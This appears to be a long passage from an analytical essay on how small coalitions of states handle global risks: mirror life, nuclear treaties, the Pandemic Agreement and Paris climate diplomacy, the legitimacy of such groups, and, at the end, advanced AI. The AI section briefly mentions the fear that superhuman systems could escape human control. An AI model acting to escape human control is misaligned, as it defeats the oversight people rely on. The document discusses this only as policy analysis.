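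Funders have acted faster than lawmakers. Hindustan Times' *'Mirror life'* reports that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a large American funder of science, has said it will not support attempts to create mirror organisms, and that the US National Science Foundation made two related grants in 2019. Britain's research funding body has only added the subject to its guidance on research that could be misused. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* quotes a biosecurity expert, Paul-Enguerrand Fady, who is disappointed that no immediate moratorium followed the warning.

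The firmest official step on mirror organisms so far is one line in a footnote to the US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy, issued on 20 July, bars federal money for experiments that make biological agents more dangerous, and the footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms to the list. The policy grew out of an older argument about experiments on viruses. Because the scientists had a clear request ready when officials were already writing rules, they did not need a treaty conference or a disaster to get it adopted.

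The policy's main weakness, stated in another footnote, is that stopping all such research would require new legislation. A university that takes federal money must report dangerous work paid for by others, but a company that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. The policy also does not restrict most purely computational design. No binding rule on such research applies worldwide. The biological weapons treaty forbids making any organism as a weapon but permits peaceful research.

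A ban on mirror life should be easier to agree on than most bans on dangerous technology. The Carnegie Endowment points out that nuclear weapons gave their owners a strategic advantage, whereas mirror bacteria seem to offer few benefits. Scientists in China, the United States and Europe agree that nobody should make them. A state that gives up the research loses little, even if a rival continues. But Barrett would class this as a case where every laboratory able to make mirror bacteria has to refrain.

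Interests conflict mainly over the steps that come before a living organism. Mirror-image molecules make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The Straits Times, in an article by hosts of the Singapore meeting, reports no consensus on how early in the research to draw a line, and suggests that scrutiny should increase as work gets closer to a complete organism. Interia's *Trwają prace nad "życiem lustrzanym"*, a Polish translation of an article from *The Economist*, calls for every country capable of the research to agree first not to fund it, and then to ban public and private work towards mirror life and require suppliers to report suspicious orders for mirror-image molecules.

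UNEP gave the ozone scientists a permanent forum and a director willing to draft a treaty. No agency plays that role for mirror life. WHO deals with health, UNESCO's committee deals with ethics, and the UN's scientific advisers can only make recommendations, so scientists and the universities that host them have had to do the organising. For now, a few public funders and foundations can do much of what a treaty would, because building a mirror bacterium would take years and a great deal of money. They will lose that control if the work becomes cheap enough for a private laboratory.

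## Case histories: crises, great powers and universal negotiations

A superpower proposed the campaign that ended smallpox, and a meteor exploded just as governments were considering what to do about asteroids. Supporters of the rival accounts think that great-power support and crises like these explain most of what was achieved. Each account also has cases that suit it better, such as the 2008 banking crash for the crisis account and the Non-Proliferation Treaty for the great-power account.

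### What crises can do

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make the best recent case that a crisis could get AI negotiations moving. The British think tank Chatham House published the paper in March, a few months before a run of AI security incidents. They argue that talks have stalled because the main players want different things, not because nobody sees the danger, so better summits won't help. Crises might, because they "compress decision timelines, weaken vetoes" and make the consequences of doing nothing obvious. The opportunity is brief, since attention moves on and old interests return.

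The paper examines three crises. The crash of 2007–08 hit every major economy at about the same time, so finance ministers had similar reasons to act. Central banks and regulators already had legal powers and understood how one bank's failure spreads to others. This helps explain why the crash led to the Financial Stability Board and the new Basel III capital rules for banks. Poorer countries also suffered but had little say in the new rules.

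WannaCry was a computer attack in May 2017 that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. Within a day it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries, and it cost Britain's health service £92 million. A security researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying a web domain. Britain then strengthened its own cyber defences, but very little changed internationally because no international body was responsible for dealing with such attacks.

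COVID-19 was far deadlier, killing more than 7 million people by the official count and perhaps 19 to 36 million in all. Governments quarrelled over the virus's origin, whom to believe and who should get vaccines first, and the WHO could not enforce anything. Chatham House treats the international response as a failure.

The largest of the three shocks did not produce the strongest institutions. Wilkinson and colleagues think reform is most likely when the harm hits all the major powers alike, the cause is clear, people accept the experts' authority and suitable institutions already exist. These conditions are sensible, but they were drawn from three cases whose outcomes the researchers already knew. The researchers also say that regimes rarely come from foresight alone, yet the Antarctic Treaty did not follow a disaster, and the ozone talks were under way before anyone reported the ozone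 hole.

Their finding about existing institutions also limits what crises can explain. If crises speed up the use of existing bodies but rarely create new ones, a crisis can explain why reform happened in a particular year, but somebody must have built those bodies beforehand.

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station on 26 April 1986 fits this pattern. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months after the explosion, on 26 September, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions. One requires governments to give prompt warning of an accident whose fallout could cross a border, and the other sets out how they can ask for and offer help.

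Existing IAEA guidelines helped governments agree quickly on the two conventions that followed Chernobyl, one on early notification and the other on emergency assistance. The agency had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, and government experts turned them into draft treaties in under four weeks. The conventions also required fairly little of states, because they apply only after an accident or radiological emergency. A treaty on running reactors safely took until 1994, and it leaves each country to regulate its own plants.

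The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had similar results. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war while their leaders waited hours for each other's messages. The following June they agreed on a direct telegraph link, the hotline. In August 1963 they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

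Test ban talks had dragged on since 1958, but the final round in Moscow took less than two weeks. Here too a text already existed, a partial ban that the United States and Britain had proposed in August 1962 and the Soviet Union had turned down. The crisis is a plausible reason for the Soviet change of mind, although Khrushchev was also quarrelling with China and may have wanted better relations with the West.

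The treaty exempted underground tests, which neither side could reliably detect without inspections they couldn't agree on. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. But the ban reduced fallout, even from countries that refused to sign. Hunt notes in *The Nuclear Club* that France moved its tests underground in 1974 and China in 1980.

The crisis account explains the Baruch Plan least well. If a shock were enough, the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 should have put nuclear weapons under international control. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the US plan to a new UN commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

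The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and the veto kept. In December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because it could not work without the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949.

The Baruch Plan met few of the conditions in the Chatham House paper. The bombs had fallen on one defeated country, and the UN commission was only a few months old. A more troubling explanation for the plan's failure is that Hiroshima showed governments what the bomb could do for its owner. Stalin ordered a crash programme within weeks. A disaster caused by a powerful weapon may persuade as many governments to acquire the weapon as to ban it, a risk that did not arise with a reactor accident like Chernobyl.

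### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a proposal from a small country. In September 1958 Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, told the UN General Assembly that the spread of nuclear weapons would make nuclear war more likely. He soon proposed a bargain in which nuclear states would not supply the weapons to other countries, and those countries would not build them.

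The Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor* uses the Irish archives to follow Aiken's campaign against the spread of nuclear weapons. NATO governments disliked the idea because the United States was planning to share nuclear weapons with its allies. Aiken withdrew his draft and asked for a vote on one paragraph, which stated only that more nuclear states would endanger peace and make disarmament harder. It passed by 37 votes to none, with 44 abstentions. He came back every year and won resolutions in 1959 and 1960. In 1961 the new Kennedy administration was willing to override its allies' objections, and the Assembly adopted a stronger resolution without a vote. Irish diplomats had worded it to avoid the question of nuclear sharing.

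Aiken did not think willing states could go much further by themselves. He believed that only the superpowers could build the treaty and that doing so was in their interest, and Ireland left the details to them.

Those talks took place in Geneva, in a committee of eighteen nations co-chaired by the United States and the Soviet Union. The two had set it up by bilateral agreement, according to a US State Department history. Their main disagreement was over a proposed NATO fleet with nuclear weapons, which Moscow feared would give West Germany a say in their use. Once the United States dropped the fleet, agreement came fairly quickly. PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* (2025), a Russian account, concludes that the two governments decided the outcome on the treaty's core articles, which ban handing over nuclear weapons and acquiring them. The American position was often a compromise,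 because Washington had to negotiate with its allies at the same time.

On 24 August 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts. The US State Department's *Aide-Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* went to American embassies around the world with a request for support.

The other states could still make small changes to the text. The Arms Control Association's *Unmet Promise* explains that the drafts mentioned nuclear disarmament only in the preamble. In September Mexico proposed a separate article obliging the nuclear states to negotiate on it. The National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (2018) traces the proposal to a fear among non-nuclear states of "being frozen indefinitely into second class status".

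Mexico's version listed specific goals, including an end to all nuclear tests and the elimination of stockpiles. The superpowers accepted an article without the list. It became Article VI, which requires negotiations "in good faith". According to a Chatham House study of the talks, the other states settled for this because they valued the treaty's security benefits too much to make their own promise depend on particular steps towards disarmament.

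Hunt describes what else they gained. Most had no prospect of building a bomb, but they had stronger neighbours who might. American allies kept the protection of American weapons. Every member got a right to peaceful nuclear technology, which in the 1960s looked like the future of energy. The treaty would initially run for only 25 years, giving them a later chance to bargain.

India's delegate said in 1967 that his government could "tolerate a nuclear weapons apartheid, but not an atomic apartheid" in economic development, and India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But over 50 countries signed it alongside the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union on 1 July 1968, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), and the treaty now has 190 parties.

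The political scientists Coe and Vaynman attribute this growth to both a cartel and a bargain. The superpowers colluded to coerce countries that refused to join or comply, but they could do this only because most countries complied willingly. In the 1970s, for example, the United States pressed both South Korea and Taiwan to abandon weapons programmes. This is close to what Nordhaus's model would predict, except that the penalties came from two superpowers instead of a large club.

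Cameron argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. If this is right, the treaty is also harder to copy, because powerful states that don't share such an interest may have no reason to negotiate a similar one.

The 2026 review conference showed how far that interest has weakened. After four weeks of talks in New York, it ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third such failure in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and complained that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its internationally inspected nuclear facilities. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026) quotes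 the conference president, Do Hung Viet, as saying that his goal had been "to make everyone equally unhappy". He did not put the draft forward because there was no consensus.

There were problems besides Iran. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that the five recognised nuclear states forced the removal of language calling on them to begin disarmament talks. Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural agreement on improving the reviews. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, had expired in February with no replacement. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful nuclear technology.

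States remain bound by the NPT when a review conference fails, and only four of the eleven conferences have agreed on a full final document. Goodman (2026) points out in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that a single regional issue caused each of the last three deadlocks, and argues that the conferences should not focus on such issues. That would make a document easier to agree on, but it would not restore the bargain on disarmament.

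The treaty has done better at its main purpose. Nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than analysts in the 1960s feared. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, notes that no state has left since North Korea in 2003, but he sees a risk that the treaty "simply fades into irrelevance". NTI, an American nuclear-security organisation, thinks the political conditions that made the treaty possible no longer exist. If so, the great-power account explains how the treaty came about but gives little reason to hope for another.

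### The Pandemic Agreement

In November 2020 Charles Michel, then president of the European Council, proposed a treaty on pandemics. The following March more than twenty presidents and prime ministers, from countries as different as Germany, Kenya and Fiji, backed the idea in a joint article with the head of WHO. The leaders of the United States, China and Russia did not sign it. The supporters were a coalition of the willing, but they took their proposal straight to a universal forum, the World Health Assembly, which agreed in December 2021 to negotiate.

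The negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2024. The United States left the talks in January 2025, when President Trump ordered its withdrawal from WHO. The Assembly adopted the agreement on 20 May 2025, a day after a committee had approved it by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. Italy abstained even though its prime minister four years earlier had signed the joint article, which shows that a coalition of leaders may not last beyond the next election.

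The agreement leaves each government in charge of its own health policy. Its most ambitious part is a system for exchanging samples of dangerous viruses for a share of the medicines that companies develop from them. Participating manufacturers would offer WHO a fifth of their vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. Governments left the details to an annex. Countries can't sign the agreement until the annex is ready (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026).

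The dispute over the annex is about trust. New viruses often appear in poorer countries, while most of the companies that can turn a sample into a vaccine are elsewhere. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007 because it expected not to be able to afford the resulting vaccine. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that the terms under discussion in July 2026 would require countries to share samples and genetic sequences quickly but would not require companies to sign enforceable contracts. Developed countries also wanted to let people use the sequences anonymously, which would make it hard for WHO to hold companies to their commitments because nobody would know who had used the data. Supporters of open access answer that registration could slow urgent research.

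Governments missed their May 2026 deadline for the annex and extended it by up to a year. In September they were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports some convergence but no consensus, with several delegations seeing no reason to rush. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reports that the French negotiator Anne-Claire Amprou returned in November to help lead the talks. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the current target as May 2027. Even if governments meet it, the treaty will not open for signature until six and a half years after Michel proposed it.

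A smaller group might have finished sooner, but it would have had trouble getting the samples. The next pandemic could begin almost anywhere, so a sharing system needs the countries where viruses emerge as much as those that make vaccines. Poorer countries also have more bargaining power when they negotiate together. A great power can try to buy what it needs from them one at a time. Since late 2025, the United States has sought health agreements with individual African countries that cover the sharing of samples. These agreements may protect Americans, but they do not guarantee vaccines for anyone else.

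### A small group at the Paris climate talks

Willing states can also form a group inside a universal forum, as the asteroid experts did at the UN. Before the 2015 UN climate conference in Paris, Tony de Brum began to gather sympathetic ministers in private. He was foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, most of which lie about two metres above the sea. The group went public as the High Ambition Coalition on 8 December, four days before the conference ended. It claimed support from the European Union and 79 African, Caribbean and Pacific countries, and the United States and Brazil joined within days.

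The coalition wanted the agreement to mention a warming limit of 1.5 degrees, to review countries' efforts every five years and to set common rules for reporting emissions. The Paris Agreement includes all three, although it only commits countries to "pursue efforts" towards the 1.5-degree limit. The coalition had no secretariat and imposed no penalties. Its strength came from including both rich and poor countries, which made it harder for large emerging economies to present their own objections as those of the whole developing world. This mix would have helped much less outside a conference where everyone was present and had a deadline.

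The coalition could influence the text but not what countries would do at home. Each government still sets its own emissions target. 2024 was the first calendar year in which the average global temperature was more than 1.5°C above its pre-industrial level.

### Would these agreements have happened anyway?

Nobody can rerun these cases without the small groups, so the judgements in this table rest on the best available clues: whether somebody else had already proposed the same thing, and whether earlier attempts without such a group had failed.

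| Case | Earlier small group | Likely result without it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank rules after 2008 | Clubs of rich countries' central banks and finance ministries | Slower and less uniform rules | Fairly high |
| Chernobyl conventions | None, but the IAEA had prepared guidelines | The same conventions | Fairly high |
| Hotline | None | The same link | High |
| Partial test ban | Non-aligned states and protesters pressed for a ban | Probably a similar treaty | Moderate |
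| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Ireland and its supporters | Probably a treaty, perhaps later | Moderate |
| Pandemic Agreement | The leaders who signed the 2021 article | Revised health rules, but perhaps no treaty | Low |
| Paris Agreement | High Ambition Coalition | An agreement with weaker wording on 1.5 degrees | Moderate |

The bank rules are the clearest case of a small group making a difference. Central bankers from about ten rich countries set up the Basel Committee in 1974, after a German bank collapsed. The G7 founded the forerunner of the Financial Stability Board in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis. Both bodies were already in place when the 2008 crisis began, and both then admitted large emerging economies. But the founders included great powers and were responding to smaller crises, so small groups, great powers and crises can each explain part of the outcome.

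The IAEA also began with a small group, since eight countries led by the United States started drafting its statute in the 1950s, but that origin is too remote to count.

The evidence is mixed on how much Ireland contributed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Western powers had already offered in August 1957, a year before Aiken's speech, not to transfer nuclear weapons out of their control. Both superpowers also had reason to fear a German bomb, and China's first test in 1964 gave them another reason to act. However, Aiken's bargain closely resembles the one in the treaty, and the preamble in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* refers to the Assembly's resolutions. If Ireland had done nothing, another country might have taken its place, since Sweden had its own draft in 1961. It is harder to imagine the superpowers adding an article on disarmament without pressure.

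Governments would almost certainly have changed something after COVID-19 even without the leaders who signed the 2021 article. The United States preferred to amend the existing International Health Regulations, and governments did so in 2024. Those leaders are probably the reason there was also a treaty, but it is too early to know how useful it will be because its annex is unfinished.

The deal between China and the United States a year before Paris had made some agreement likely. Small island states had been asking for a 1.5-degree limit since at least 2009. The coalition brought them allies at the right moment, although the French hosts were working towards a similar compromise.

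The Baruch Plan had a small group of states behind it. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada, which had worked together on the bomb, jointly called for the UN commission that later debated the plan. The plan had willing founders, the backing of a great power and a universal organisation to debate it, and it came soon after a catastrophe. It failed because the Soviet Union wanted its own bomb, and a larger group of willing states would almost certainly not have changed that.

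## By what right a few act for all

The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan partly because the plan would have let other countries punish it without its consent. Its motives were not pure, but almost any state could fairly make the same objection. A coalition that sets out to protect humanity makes decisions for billions of people who had no part in choosing it. Whether it has the right to do so is a separate question from whether it succeeds.

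In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a standard for judging whether an institution has the right to make rules and back them with penalties or rewards. They call this right normative legitimacy and distinguish it from people's belief that the institution has it.

People disagree about whether the right to act for all comes from fair procedure or from results. A treaty that every state helped to write but that changed nothing has only procedure in its favour, while a few navies that seize a cargo of nerve gas without anyone's permission can point only to the result.

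### What outsiders are owed

Buchanan and Keohane reject the idea that a global institution needs the consent of every state to be legitimate. Many governments abuse their own citizens and so have no legitimacy to pass on, and requiring their agreement would give "a legitimacy veto to tyrannies". Global institutions also can't be democratic in the way that states are, because there is no world electorate with a shared political life. The consent of democracies counts for more, but it isn't enough. A poor democracy has little choice but to join the World Trade Organization, and rich democracies answer to their own voters, not to the foreigners their decisions affect.

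Under Buchanan and Keohane's own standard, an institution should normally have the continuing consent of democratic states. It should not persist in violating basic human rights, it should provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and its conduct should roughly match its stated aims and procedures. It should also give outsiders the information they need to judge all this, and a real chance to challenge its rules and goals. The standard allows for a serious failing if the alternative is bad enough and the institution seems able to correct itself.

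They had bodies like the World Trade Organization in mind, and one of their arguments works less well for small coalitions. They answer the claim that universal consent protects weak states from strong ones by arguing that weak states usually have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than inside them. But a small coalition may itself be a few powerful states acting outside the institutions to which all states belong.

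Openness matters most when a coalition acts for everyone, because the countries it excludes can't ask questions from the inside. The coalition owes them published reasons, evidence they can check and a way to get a bad rule changed, though not necessarily a vote. Buchanan and Keohane compare a secretive institution to someone selling a used car who won't let a mechanic look at it, which entitles the buyer to assume the worst.

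The Proliferation Security Initiative does badly by this standard because nobody outside the governments involved can check what it has achieved. The Nuclear Suppliers Group publishes its guidelines, but it damaged its integrity when it granted India an exemption in 2008.

### The warning from Iraq

*Coalitions of the Willing and Responsibilities to Protect* (Erskine, 2014) traces the phrase "coalition of the willing" to 1990–91, when the United States led a force against Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. The UN Security Council had authorised that war. In March 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain gave up seeking a resolution to authorise a second war against Iraq, and the invasion went ahead without one.

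A week after the 2003 invasion of Iraq began, the White House published a list of 49 countries in the coalition. Only a few of them had sent troops. Costa Rica, which has no army, objected to being on the list, and its constitutional court later ruled that the government's support for the war was invalid. The list was supposed to make up for the lack of UN Security Council authorisation, but the number of supporters can't do that, particularly when some of the countries counted deny their support.

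The invading states justified the war by claiming that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which turned out not to exist. UN inspectors were still searching for them when the invasion began and had asked for several more months. More than a hundred thousand Iraqi civilians, who had no say in the decision to invade, died in the violence that followed.

The case for invading Iraq was also uncomfortably close to the case for acting early on existential risks. In October 2002 President George W. Bush said that America could not wait for final proof, which might come as a mushroom cloud. Bostrom similarly argues for acting on foresight. This reasoning isn't wrong in itself, but it can justify almost anything if the people using it are also the only judges of the evidence.

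To avoid a repeat of Iraq, One World Trust includes safeguards in its plan for accelerated global action. Anyone who starts an initiative should be open about it, consider impartial evidence, keep those affected informed and involved, and respect human rights, the rule of law and the principles of the UN. The UN would keep a public register of initiatives, and its bodies could start or support them.

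Several of these principles would have counted against the invasion, but nobody would have had the power to enforce them. The register contains no judgment of the initiatives it lists. Each initiative is supposed to seek the General Assembly's endorsement, but a vote at the end of the process can't undo a war. The safeguards suit a campaign for a treaty, which governments can still refuse to sign, much better than any action that is hard to reverse.

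### The countries left out

Small groups can also act unjustly without using force. In *Moving Forward in the Climate Negotiations*, Eckersley (2012) considers proposals to leave climate talks to the major emitters. She calls this "elitist, procedurally unjust, and likely to be self-serving". The countries that have done most to cause the problem would decide how much of it to solve, without the countries likely to suffer most from it.

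Those countries have used their place in universal talks to good effect. At the UN climate conference in 2022, governments agreed to create a fund to help vulnerable countries cope with losses from climate change. IIED's *The power of the process* attributes the fund to years of gradual work and the final political push that the UN forum provided. Three years later, the group of least developed countries proposed tripling the money for adapting to climate change, and other groups took up the proposal. The largest emitters would probably not have started either effort by themselves.

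Supporters of small groups reasonably reply that if every state must agree, one government can deny protection to all the others, as Russia and the United States showed in the talks on autonomous weapons. Doing nothing also imposes risks on people who haven't agreed to them. A country that runs a dangerous laboratory endangers its neighbours without their consent, and future generations can't consent to anything. Eckersley herself accepts that universal talks are unlikely to produce a climate treaty in time.

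The risks of inaction justify doing something, but they don't show that the proposed action is right or that those proposing it should make the choice. Eckersley would change who is in the small group by creating a climate council to represent the states most capable of acting, those most responsible for the problem and those most vulnerable to it. The council would be part of the UN climate convention and answer to it. Small ministerial meetings already run beside the UN talks. Just Security's *W(h)ither Climate “Multilateralism”?* (2026) mentions one in Brussels in June, led by the European Union, Canada and China. A council would guarantee the most vulnerable states a place in such a group.

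Her formula would suit an asteroid heading for Earth. The capable states are those with rockets, and the vulnerable ones lie along the line of possible impact points. It is harder to apply to an engineered pandemic, where everyone is vulnerable. The poorest countries would probably have the strongest claim to a seat, because they would be the last to get a vaccine. Somebody would also have to choose their representatives, and if the council answered to a convention run by consensus, the convention might still block its proposals.

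### A duty to form a coalition

The political scientist Toni Erskine argues that states sometimes have a duty to form a coalition, and that they are to blame if they don't.

Erskine borrows an example from the philosopher Virginia Held. Three strangers see a building collapse and trap a man, who is bleeding badly. They could save him by lifting the beams together, but each has a different plan, and he dies while they argue. Although none of them could have saved him alone, Held blames them for failing to agree on a way to decide. Erskine argues that states that could stop a mass atrocity only by acting together likewise have a duty to organise themselves when the UN can't or won't respond.

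The duty falls on the members because Erskine doesn't think a coalition can have duties of its own. It has no settled way of making decisions that bind the whole group, and it may not exist until after the crisis begins. Acting together increases each member's responsibility, because each can achieve more than it could alone. Members also remain obliged to build permanent organisations that can do the job better next time.

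Collins (2014), in *Are ‘Coalitions of the Willing’ Moral Agents?*, disagrees and thinks coalitions can be held responsible as groups. This matters to anyone a coalition harms, because each member might blame another. Governments could agree in advance who pays for any harm. A 1972 treaty already makes countries that launch a space object together jointly liable for the damage it does, but it is unclear whether this would cover an asteroid they had pushed off course.

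Erskine later extended the argument to existential threats such as nuclear war and climate change, and arguably AI. She calls the groups that states ought to form "coalitions of the obligated". The argument is a good answer to middle powers that say they are too weak to act. But Held's strangers only had to move some beams, and nobody else stood to lose from the rescue. A duty to help doesn't by itself include a right to give others orders. Erskine acknowledges that governments could use such a duty as an excuse to bypass the UN, as some have done before, and she wants explicit guidelines on when it applies.

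### What people think of small groups

A coalition will struggle if people think it has no right to act, even if it does. The evidence comes mostly from surveys about climate policy. Gampfer (2016), in *Minilateralism or the UNFCCC?*, looked at public support for small climate groups and for the UN convention, and at whether a small group might become more popular if, for example, it covered a larger share of emissions or imposed sanctions on non-members. Huseby, Hovi and Skodvin (2024), in *Protecting Future Generations Through Minilateralism*, cite his article among several showing that small groups get modest support at best from both the public and elites.

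People's view of whether international governance is legitimate seems to depend on both procedure and results. In survey experiments published in 2013, Bernauer and Gampfer found that people regarded climate negotiations as more legitimate when civil-society groups took part. In 2019, Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg reported an experiment in four countries on international bodies for the economy, security and climate. Both fair procedure and good performance increased people's belief in a body's legitimacy, though fewer of the qualities tested made a difference for climate bodies than for economic ones.

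*Does international pooling of authority affect the perceived legitimacy of global governance?* describes another experiment, with about 1,600 people each in Germany and the United States. It concludes that there may be room to give global institutions more authority if both their procedures and their results are good. This is mildly encouraging for a coalition that wants to do more than talk. But Germany and the United States would found many such coalitions, so their citizens' views are a poor guide to how excluded countries would react.

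A coalition formed to reduce an existential risk would also find it hard to demonstrate good results. If it prevents a catastrophe, sceptics can say that none would have happened anyway. Because it can't count on its record to win people over, it needs fair procedures more than a trade body does.

Officials' views are less well documented. In late 2019 and 2020, Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy for *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (2021). They included civil servants in the UK government, the US Congress, the UN and the European Commission, as well as people in companies and campaign groups. Many thought existing arrangements were inadequate. A UN official who worked on health security said that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late".

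Several of them expected more from bodies outside government, such as scientific networks and funders, than from new agreements between states. But one worried about policy "shaped by the lived experiences of a few". Another described helping a senior aide in Congress change a few words in a directive, which sent a significant amount of money to ethics research related to catastrophic risk. The member of Congress neither cared about the subject nor really understood it. The research may well be worthwhile, but voters could hardly notice this kind of influence, let alone challenge it. Campaigners who work discreetly with sympathetic officials, as Daws recommends, risk the same problem.

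Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people, starting with contacts they trusted and asking them for introductions to others. People who were already interested in catastrophic risks may therefore be over-represented, and Nathan and Hyams don't claim that the group represents policymakers in general. The interviews show that people in several parts of government are dissatisfied with existing institutions, but not that officials would accept a small coalition as a replacement.

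### Does legitimacy cost results?

Naím argues for small groups on the assumption that fewer countries can agree on more. The earlier cases suggest that coalitions often face a less stark choice between fairness and effectiveness than they would if this were always true.

Countries left out of a coalition are less likely to comply when it later needs something from them, such as virus samples for a vaccine. Even if they have nothing to withhold, they may organise against the coalition, as critics of the Antarctic Treaty did at the UN. China also objects to AI groups that exclude it.

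Exclusion can also bring no benefit. The Major Economies Forum and the Asia-Pacific Partnership left out most of the world and still agreed on very little. In *A minilateral solution for global climate change?*, Robert Falkner concludes that small groups are unlikely to overcome the main obstacles to an ambitious climate agreement, though he thinks they can improve political dialogue and make it easier for great powers to bargain. In an earlier version, Falkner (2015) also suggests that clubs might restore some of the climate regime's legitimacy. That is plausible where powerful states would otherwise leave, but their approval doesn't settle whether the result is fair to everyone else.

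Including outsiders weakens an agreement mainly when they have a veto, as in the talks on autonomous weapons. The landmine negotiators could safely include the reluctant United States because they could outvote it. A coalition can give outsiders a hearing and a vote, but no veto, without giving up its aims. Including everyone may even help when interests are similar, as it did in the experiments by Dannenberg and colleagues.

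A vote can't make a powerful state comply, as supporters of the treaty banning nuclear weapons have found. When only a few states have a weapon, a rule they reject has some legitimacy but little effect.

### Restraining members and restraining others

Huseby and colleagues answer Eckersley by arguing that a climate club mainly needs to justify the pressure it puts on countries that stay out, rather than their exclusion. The club they have in mind is open to any country that accepts its obligations. They start from Buchanan and Keohane's conditions and add that penalties must be proportionate, an idea familiar from debates about just wars.

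They imagine a club in which Russia, China and Iran commit to substantial nuclear disarmament, offer trade benefits to other nuclear powers that join and impose mild sanctions on those that don't. They argue that it would be odd to call this club illegitimate just because its members aren't democracies. The example is persuasive, but partly because the founders give up something valuable before asking anything of others. A club of nuclear powers that kept its own weapons and penalised newcomers would have a much weaker claim to legitimacy.

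How much a coalition owes outsiders therefore depends on what it does to them.

| What the coalition does | Example | What outsiders can fairly demand |
|---|---|---|
| Restrains only its members | Landmine ban | Very little, unless the danger moves to them |
| Refuses to sell something | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Published criteria that apply to every buyer |
| Penalises non-members | Ozone treaty's trade restrictions | Membership on terms they can afford, and proportionate penalties |
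| Uses force | Invasion of Iraq | Independent evidence and authorisation beforehand |

A coalition that restricts only its own members can still affect other countries. A director of a non-governmental organisation told Nathan and Hyams that if one country regulates a technology, companies may move to places without the same rules. A coalition that bans risky experiments at home might therefore owe some help to the countries where its scientists go.

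Open membership can also be hard for poor countries to take up. In one model that Huseby and colleagues draw on, each member must spend 1 per cent of its national income every year on reducing emissions. That is affordable for Norway but a serious burden for Malawi, so a tariff on countries that don't join would punish some of them for being poor. The ozone treaty gave poorer countries extra time and money, which made its trade restrictions fairer and helped to win members.

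Bostrom's argument for using force is plausible only where a single holdout could endanger everyone. A coalition that acted on this argument would need better evidence than the public got about Iraq. It might be unable to publish that evidence, since explaining why a virus is so dangerous could help someone make it. The founders would then have to show the evidence in confidence to experts from countries outside the coalition, including countries that opposed the action, and accept that those experts might say no.

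## A case in progress: advanced AI

The groups of states now forming around advanced AI have so far mostly made promises, worked on testing methods and issued warnings. None of them claims a right to use force, or even to penalise a country for building a dangerous system.

People who regard AI as an existential risk mainly fear systems that outperform humans at nearly everything and escape human control. Experts disagree about how likely this is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation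 that wants governments to stop anyone from building such a system until it can be done safely.

### The Paris Call

Governments held their first summit on the dangers of advanced AI in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration there. In Seoul the following May, 16 companies each promised to set limits on the risks they would accept, and not to develop a model they couldn't keep within those limits. At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement.

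A more practical result of the summits was a network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments had set up to test advanced models. Ten founding members, including the United States but not China, formed the network in November 2024 to compare methods.

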